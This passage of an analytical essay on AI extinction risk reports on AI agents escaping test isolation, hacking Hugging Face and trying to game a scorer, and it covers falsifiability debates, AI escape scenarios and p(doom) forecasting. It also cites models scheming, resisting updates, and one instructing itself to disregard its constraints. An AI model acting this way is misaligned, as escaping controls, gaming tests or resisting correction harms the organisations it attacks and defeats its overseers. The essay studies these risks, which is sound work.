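The cases also differ in how the agents reached the internet. Anthropic may have left internet access open in its tests by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through the controls meant to keep them offline. In each case, the developers overestimated how well they had isolated their tests. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, which makes it harder to dismiss the coordination as a quirk of one model.

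### Which links the incident supports

The attack is direct evidence for several of the steps between a test result and a civilisational harm. The agents were able to break into a real company, did so without authorisation, and obtained the necessary access themselves. They also coordinated well enough to do things that a single agent probably could not have done. Their judgement was less impressive, as they spent days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist and never found a general way to do it.

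We can learn less from the incident about whether people could stop such a group. Detection was the weak point, because OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Once people acted, the measures worked. Some agents responded to losing access by reporting it to the board or waiting for access to return. But nobody confronted the agents during the attack, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how they would respond to a determined attempt to shut them down.

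Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The delay in noticing the attack partly supports her view, because a more capable group of agents could do more in the same time. No one has tested whether such a group could also withstand people's efforts to stop it.

The agents also did not show that they could keep going by themselves. The attack faded when many of their runs ended on 12 July. But on 19 July, agents from a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of OpenAI's package service. The danger from a group of agents can therefore outlast the group if later agents can use what it left behind.

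The damage was largely reversible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company could not undo the copying of private data, but that loss was far smaller than one that would stop a civilisation from recovering.

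## Whether the claim that AI will cause extinction can be tested

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from able to end civilisation, and nobody has observed a system that could. The best-known argument that such a system would kill everyone is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critics object that no observation could count against this argument.

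### The book's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. By superintelligence they mean a machine that is better than every human at almost every mental task. Their reasoning, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, has roughly seven premises:

| Premise | Systems it concerns |
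|---|---|
| Developers grow AI systems by training and cannot read what the resulting numbers mean | Present systems |
| Training a system to succeed gives it something like wants | Present systems, extended to future ones |
| Those wants only roughly match what the developers intended | Present systems, extended to future ones |
| Somebody will eventually build a superintelligence | Future systems |
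| A superintelligence with such wants would prefer a world with no room for people | Systems nobody has observed |
| It would defeat humanity | Systems nobody has observed |
| Safety methods must work on the first try, because developers can test them only on systems too weak to kill everyone | The step from present systems to superintelligence |

Here, saying that a system "wants" something means only that it acts as if it did, whether or not it feels anything. A chess engine, for example, defends its queen and sets traps as if it wanted to win. The third premise relies on an analogy with evolution, which favoured humans who reproduced, yet people crave ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up wanting something strange that coincided with helpfulness only during training.

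An AI system might leave people nowhere to live without hating them. If it did not care about people, and running more computers better served its goals, it might cover the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting such a system to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. The claim is falsifiable by Popper's criterion, because it would be refuted if somebody built one and people were still alive long afterwards. But if the claim is true, the test would kill everyone who could record the result. Yudkowsky and Soares also give no date by which superintelligence must arrive, so its absence doesn't count against their claim.

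Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025). That failed prediction is a reason to trust his confidence less. But as Shariatmadari points out, a serial doom-monger can still be right, and the failure has little bearing on the premises in the table.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

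Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN in September 2026, "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." The institute is a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and Khlaaf used to work on safety at OpenAI. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar complaint in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, asking what would falsify the hypothesis that AI will cause extinction.

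In the same story, the computer scientist Eric Xing asked for a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes policy. He pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, yet laws and supply controls keep the weapons rare. Khlaaf noted that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Soares replied that he was worried about an AI that could start from almost nothing and acquire its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that took over existing weapons.

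This reply makes the argument very hard to challenge, because whenever a critic shows that one route to extinction is blocked, Soares can say that a superintelligence would find another that nobody has thought of. He has a point, because a beginner can safely predict losing to a strong chess engine without knowing what moves it will make. But the beginner's confidence rests on a long record of people losing to chess engines, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

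Vague terms can also make a claim hard to refute. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball calls artificial general intelligence, as the industry describes it, an arbitrary collection of abilities with no scientific meaning. He mainly objects that the industry has set the terms of the extinction debate. His criticism of the term applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who avoid it because people disagree about its meaning, although their own phrase "almost every mental task" is also imprecise.

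Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the outcome. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote with Thiergart about the limits of AI evaluations.) They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand that the two produce a hostile superintelligence. But they argue that a theory of how training shapes motives is unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives.

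Barnett and colleagues find no testable predictions in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its main chapter on misalignment includes a fictional dialogue between aliens and a series of scenes about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems. When today's systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training selects for friendly behaviour regardless of what underlies it. Barnett and colleagues answer that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

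Their last complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, yet have maintained that their theory was compatible with each new development. If a theory makes no predictions in advance and can be reconciled with whatever happens, its agreement with events is not evidence for it.

### Evidence that fits either way

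Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with treating good behaviour as concealment and bad behaviour as confirmation. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model has alien drives, and let $G$ mean that it behaves well in some test. Then

$$P(H) = P(G)\,P(H \mid G) + P(\neg G)\,P(H \mid \neg G).$$

The probability of $H$ before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after the two possible results, so if one result would raise it, the other has to lower it. Someone who would become more worried whichever result occurred should already have been more worried before the test.

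The two changes need not be the same size. Suppose that $H$ starts at 50 per cent, and that a model misbehaves in a difficult test 30 per cent of the time if it has alien drives and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Misbehaviour raises the probability of $H$ to 75 per cent, while good behaviour lowers it only to about 44 per cent, so it is reasonable to learn more from one failure than from one success. But successes add up, and after ten good results in a row in independent tests, the probability falls to about 7 per cent.

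Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, complains that people worried about alignment often count evidence that supports their worry but not evidence against it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users in 2023, they counted it as bad news, but they did not count the rarity of such incidents since then as good news. In a talk in December 2025, he called this "counter to Bayesianism". He had joined Anthropic by then, though he wrote the essay before joining and was speaking for himself.

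Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary conditions. If so, the likelihood ratio for an ordinary conversation is about 1, and millions of pleasant conversations do not favour either theory. This weakens one of Barnett and colleagues' arguments, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts frequent plots to kill everyone, yet people rarely if ever catch an AI in one.

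The supplement instead gives six kinds of example from unusual situations. They include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware, and a hypothetical scenario in which nine of ten models appeared willing to kill a person rather than be updated. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person.

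The list can't show which theory is right, because it contains only failures. To use it as evidence, we would need to know how many comparable situations ended well and how many failures each theory had predicted. Both sides also need to say what "alien" excludes. If blackmail, flattery and antisemitism can all count as either alien or human, they don't help us decide between the theories.

### Why nobody should test the hypothesis directly

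Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether science could settle the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The claim is much like the book's, and they take no side on whether it is true. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the observation in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It applies to systems capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may be impossible to build.

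The direct test would be to build a powerful AI system and give it a goal, but nobody should do this unless they are already confident that it won't cause extinction. Less direct experiments usually require more powerful AI too, so they would add to any risk. Kovarik and colleagues therefore look for a theoretical model, a simplified world in which researchers could work out what a powerful system would do.

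Such a model can be inaccurate and still be useful for checking a particular argument. In their example, Alice points a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says that it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A crude model could test Bob's argument, but only if the Moon moves in it. They apply the same reasoning to the argument for extinction, where each step requires the model to have some feature:

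| Step in the argument | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| People can't specify their values exactly | Concepts such as harm must not be simple labels built into the model |
| An imperfect goal gives the system reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources | Almost everything in the model can be changed or dismantled |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction |
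| A powerful system can get round restrictions | At least one means of doing so exists in the model |

A model with two possible actions called "help" and "harm" fails the first condition. Most video games fail the second, because their scenery is inert. According to the paper, any one of four features satisfies the fourth: other agents that respond flexibly to the system, the ability to make copies of itself, restrictions that are physically part of the world, or processes that its designer doesn't know about.

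Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a way to manipulate its overseer that nobody had foreseen.

Two more conditions apply whatever the argument. Somebody must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate, and an outstanding team of experts must be able to find strategies for each goal and prove that they are near-optimal. If the experts could not do this, the model can still be useful for experiments, but not for rigorous proof.

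It is hard for a model to include every feature the argument needs and still be simple enough to analyse. Experts can solve some versions of poker completely, but a mathematical model of poker leaves out the possibility of dismantling the table for resources. The real world has every feature the argument needs, but it is far too complicated to solve. Each added feature seems to make a model harder to analyse, so nobody may be able to analyse one with all of them. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to assess the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not the danger is real.

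This is a conjecture about difficulty. They have not proved that every suitable model is too complex, and suggest that researchers might split the problem into smaller parts and study each with a manageable model. Nobody has yet found a simplification for AI like the one physicists used for atmospheric ignition, though one may exist.

If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the hypothesis that AI will cause extinction is untestable now, which is a less serious fault than being unfalsifiable. Their conclusion does not support the hypothesis either. The complexity that makes it untestable would also prevent anyone from proving that a superintelligence would be safe.

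### Looking for trouble in the premises

Researchers can't safely test the conclusion that AI will cause extinction, but they can test the premises that lead to it. Refuting one premise would defeat the book's argument, although humanity might still die out for some other reason. Three of the premises imply predictions that researchers can compare with what they had seen by late 2026.

**Training produces goals that nobody intended.** This premise would gain support if systems went rogue to pursue goals that made no sense to anyone, and if they behaved worse as their circumstances became less familiar. It would lose support if more capable systems kept behaving well in unfamiliar circumstances.

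The claim rests on an analogy with evolution that there are reasons to doubt. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Carlsmith adds that evolution could not give early humans the aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, however, learns what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in its training, so these concepts can shape its motives.

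When he wrote the essay, Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal of its own. Models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task, follow a principle from their training or play a recognisable character. Some may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He warned that the situation could change fast. He also found some of the models' written reasoning creepy. One model, while considering whether to cheat, kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions".

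The attack on Hugging Face fits Carlsmith's description. The agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, which is strong evidence against the view that developers can easily get AI to do as they ask. But the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored, which is understandable for systems trained to earn high scores. Anthropic's Hacker Opus learned to cheat but did no worse on unrelated safety tests. This is evidence against the idea that flawed training makes a model's motives worse in general, though it comes from a single experiment on one model.

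Observation therefore strongly supports the modest claim that training often produces unintended behaviour. It gives much less support to the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

Yudkowsky and Soares might say that the modest claim is enough, because even slightly wrong values would be fatal in an all-powerful system. Carlsmith largely accepts this for a system that is free to reshape the world to suit its own long-term aims, but he denies that developers need to build such a system. An assistant that follows instructions safely can have odd motives, provided that they don't lead to disaster in the situations it actually meets.

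Carlsmith compares AI systems that have strange drives with image classifiers. Researchers can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus. No human would make that mistake, yet classifiers are reliable enough for many uses. However, an intelligent system is rarely looking for ways to exploit a classifier's mistakes, whereas a superintelligence might look for gaps in its own restrictions. Carlsmith acknowledges that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.

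The claim that AI will surpass people at almost every mental task would become less likely if progress stopped, or if some important abilities failed to improve while others did. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about it in open letters in October 2026. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until it reaches omniscience. He wrote that an intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

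Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved them easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander counts this as another failed prediction, though someone can doubt that AI will improve exponentially and still expect it to improve.

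He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests from grammar to programming. This is evidence that progress in one skill can help predict progress in others. But the remaining 20 per cent may still be important, and systems that share a general factor can still have serious weaknesses, such as those Epoch AI found when it gave models some of its own work to do.

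The exchange shows that sceptics can also make falsifiable predictions, and that some of theirs have failed. But Alexander's claim is only partly testable. He expects each generation of GPT models to be better than the last, which a disappointing GPT-7 would contradict. He also accepts that progress will level off eventually, and says that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point. Progress could therefore level off before reaching the superintelligence that the book describes. Even if it does not, an AI skilled at solving problems would still face Pinker's other limit, the need to learn by experiment.

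Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods must work on the first try, because developers can learn from mistakes only until AI becomes able to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and say that AI systems will pass through a similar stage. They also say that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and correcting them.

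Even if progress is gradual, there would still be a first system strong enough to win. But the last safe system would closely resemble that first dangerous one, so lessons from it would be more likely to carry over. A safety method that worked for several generations and then suddenly failed would support the premise. The premise would be weaker if systems became able to resist correction in some settings and developers repeatedly corrected them anyway.

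The events of 2026 do not clearly match either description. OpenAI largely repaired the failures of its long-running model, and people stopped the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI was slow to recognise the agents as its own. Scripps News reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further misbehaviour, including an unreleased model generating an instruction to itself to "disregard its normal constraints". People can still correct mistakes, but more capable systems keep making new ones, and none of these systems was strong enough to prevent people from correcting it.

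Even less is known about whether a superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a fictional AI called Sable might do it by stealing its own parameters, starting a pandemic and inventing microscopic factories. Kraus objects that, in the story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI even during a plague that lasts for years. He adds that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then and oppose it. Researchers could watch for earlier signs, such as AI systems that survive a determined attempt to shut them down, or robots that build more robots without human help. Nobody had seen either by late 2026. Their absence is only weak evidence against the premise, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that present systems can do these things.

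### Speculative but not dismissible

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) accepts that arguments about superintelligence are speculative but denies that this is a reason to dismiss them. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence, such as rumours about where the defendant was, because reliable rules matter more than quick verdicts. Scientists likewise reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but they establish facts that people can agree on whatever they believed before.

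Her example is the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 made the first estimate of how far human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years to form, and until then his claim was speculative, though it was broadly right.

The example proves less than it seems to, because people remember Arrhenius for having been right. A fair sample of speculative warnings would also include Malthus's forecast of disaster from overpopulation and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, both of which Shariatmadari mentions. Arrhenius also had measurements of how much heat the air absorbs and a calculation that other scientists could repeat and correct, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares offer nothing comparable. Still, Arrhenius's case shows that a claim can be true long before anyone can establish it.

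Cotra wants governments to keep their scientific standards, because she thinks looser ones would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans and other harmful policies than to good rules for AI. She hopes research will catch up, because observation has already settled several disputes. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and developers have now done all three.

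Those developments count against anyone who predicted that people would be more careful. They don't favour either Yudkowsky or Carlsmith, who both expect powerful agents but disagree about whether safe ones are achievable. An observation can favour one view over another only if the two predict different things, and optimists have as much reason as pessimists to say in advance what would change their minds. Barnett and colleagues come close by predicting a long middle period in which developers can find and correct problems. A sudden jump from controllable to uncontrollable systems would refute that prediction, though perhaps too late for anyone to act on the evidence.

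Research may be too slow to give an earlier answer. Cotra recalls a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat it with tools from later that year, the experiment failed because some programmers dropped out or switched tasks to avoid doing their usual work without AI. She still thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, partly because each new generation of AI gives them more to study and may speed up the research.

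## Probabilities of extinction from AI

Nobody can safely test whether AI will cause human extinction, but many people estimate the probability, which AI researchers call their "p(doom)". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he wrote this after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, though he considered the risk from existing models low. His estimate was therefore about future systems and could not have come from testing present ones.

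Critics objected to the number as much as to the worry behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that most people would take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thought it made a wild claim seem authoritative. Some people who share Hubinger's concern also doubt such figures. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

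Shendruk and The Irish Times both gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, about six years too early. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would be about 4 per cent over four years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to produce such numbers ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the project brought together 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats to humanity.

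According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. A permanent loss of human control that left at least 5,000 people alive did not count as extinction.

The participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts over four months. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, the organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. The median estimates for 2100 were:

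| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

Members of each group disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University report the spread in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less.

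Four months of argument in the tournament hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

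Some participants gave more ordinary explanations when they discussed the results online. One had waited more than a week for replies to his arguments and had forgotten the details by then. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

The experts were also not a representative sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages made the estimates about a million times lower. One of the institute's staff guessed that the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed.

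Other surveys have produced very different figures, partly because they asked different people different questions. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers whose median estimate was 10 per cent for extinction or extreme disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate after the event was 70 per cent, but the question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey report.

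### Whether accurate forecasters were less worried

A natural way to choose between 0.38 and 3 per cent would be to trust the group that has predicted other events more accurately. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more severely. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

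The four outcomes favour the experts, but by much less than the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying together the ratios between the two groups' probabilities. The outcomes all depended on the same rapid progress, so they were not independent tests. They are also evidence about who understood AI progress, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting extinction.

The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending current trends.

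The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The two could still be related, since 38 questions are a small sample and many of them had little to do with AI. But nobody can yet use the participants' records to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

### The case against using the numbers

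Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, to a theory or to their own good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

An insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction from AI, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, even for car accidents, but think that the choice for AI takes far too much judgement to be reasonable.

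A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts. They also know how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases, so they can estimate how often large ones happen. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how people respond to them.

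That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and the usual evidence for that is a good record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is practically impossible to check this for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

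That number is so large because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides most of the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. The number falls much further if all the questions concern rare events. Let $\varepsilon$ be the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster gives, here 0.01, and suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The better forecaster then gains about $\varepsilon/4$ per question on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/2$. The number of questions needed for a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead is roughly

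$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times \sqrt{\varepsilon}/2}{\varepsilon/4}\right)^2 \approx \frac{10.8}{\varepsilon} \approx 1{,}100.$$

A tournament with a thousand questions about rare events would be a huge undertaking, but it is possible, so overestimation of rare events can in principle be detected. But the winner would have shown skill only at forecasting the kinds of event in the tournament, which might not extend to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes is therefore stronger than their objection about scoring.

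They also expect the errors to lean towards overestimates. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between several low numbers has a reason to choose one of the higher ones.

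*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* is a 2026 republication of a 2024 essay, with a new preface. In the preface, Narayanan and his co-author write that estimates of extinction risk from AI are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they support forecasts of other things. Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects on AI.

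The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy*, a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts. The newspaper quotes her book as saying that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the forecasts do harm, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises them safety. But frightened people might instead demand stricter control of the AI companies, so her claim about harm is also a prediction that needs evidence. Véliz also writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she does not regard all the guesses as equally bad.

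### What ten quiet years would show

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1.$$

Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible would now favour the lower one by about 52 to 48. If the forecasters repeated their predictions every decade, that person would favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1 only after more than 300 years of survival. For the tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI, survival until 2100 would favour the superforecasters over the AI experts by a factor of about 1.03.

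Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, has since helped to set up the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to Harford, it uses AI systems to forecast AI disasters, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds upwards. The forecast chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people is less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

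Smaller disasters are useful for testing forecasts because people would survive to record them, and because forecasts about them can differ more. Suppose a pessimist gives a 50 per cent chance of an AI accident killing a thousand people by 2030, and an optimist gives 5 per cent. An accident would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1, and its absence would favour the optimist by nearly 2 to 1. But this test works only if the two sides disagree about the smaller disasters. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 short-term indicators, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction were very different.

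### Deciding with a doubtful number

People have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone has a good estimate, and each decision implies something about the risk. Let $p$ be the probability of extinction, $L$ the loss if it happens, and $r$ the fraction of the risk that a precaution would remove. If the precaution costs $C$, it is worth taking, on a simple calculation of expected losses, when

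$$p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

Suppose a precaution would halve the risk and that $L$ is eight billion lives. If the precaution's downsides are as bad as losing 80,000 lives, the threshold is 0.002 per cent. A government that rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never mentions a probability. Both groups' medians are far above the threshold, so the government doesn't need to decide which group is right. If the downsides are instead as bad as losing 80 million lives, perhaps because slower progress would delay medical treatments, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. The precaution would then be worth taking if the AI experts' median is right, but not if the superforecasters' is.

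A doctoral researcher made a similar point in a discussion on Marcus's blog, proposing to work out the thresholds for particular decisions before estimating the risk. This makes a range more useful than a single figure. Someone who can defend only a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent can still justify the first precaution, though the second remains undecided. One of Hanania's readers argued that risks of 2 and 17 per cent call for much the same response. A range also better reflects how little forecasters know, but its ends are as hard to justify as a single number.

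The calculation has weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if the loss includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold falls almost to zero and extinction risk outweighs every other problem. The fraction $r$ may also be harder to estimate than $p$. One of their readers pointed out that AI has no obvious baseline for measuring a precaution's effect, since companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Forecasters who give low probabilities may likewise be assuming that governments will act, in which case their forecasts do not justify inaction.

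The mathematician Timothy Gowers is undecided about the risk but has joined the advisory panel of an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He calculates that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives on average if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows whether mathematicians could lower the probability by that much.

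Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice also relies on a forecast. They recommend measures that are useful across a range of possible risks, and they reject restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. They think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, but that is a principle about legitimate government and doesn't reduce the risk.

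### Building an estimate from scenarios

Analysts can describe how extinction from AI might come about and estimate the probability of each step, instead of guessing the overall probability directly. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors in this way since the 1970s. They start with an event such as a broken cooling pipe, ask whether each safety system would work, and follow every combination of successes and failures to its outcome. They then multiply the probabilities of the events in each sequence to get the probability of that sequence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts considered how to do something similar for AI. They concentrated on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control.

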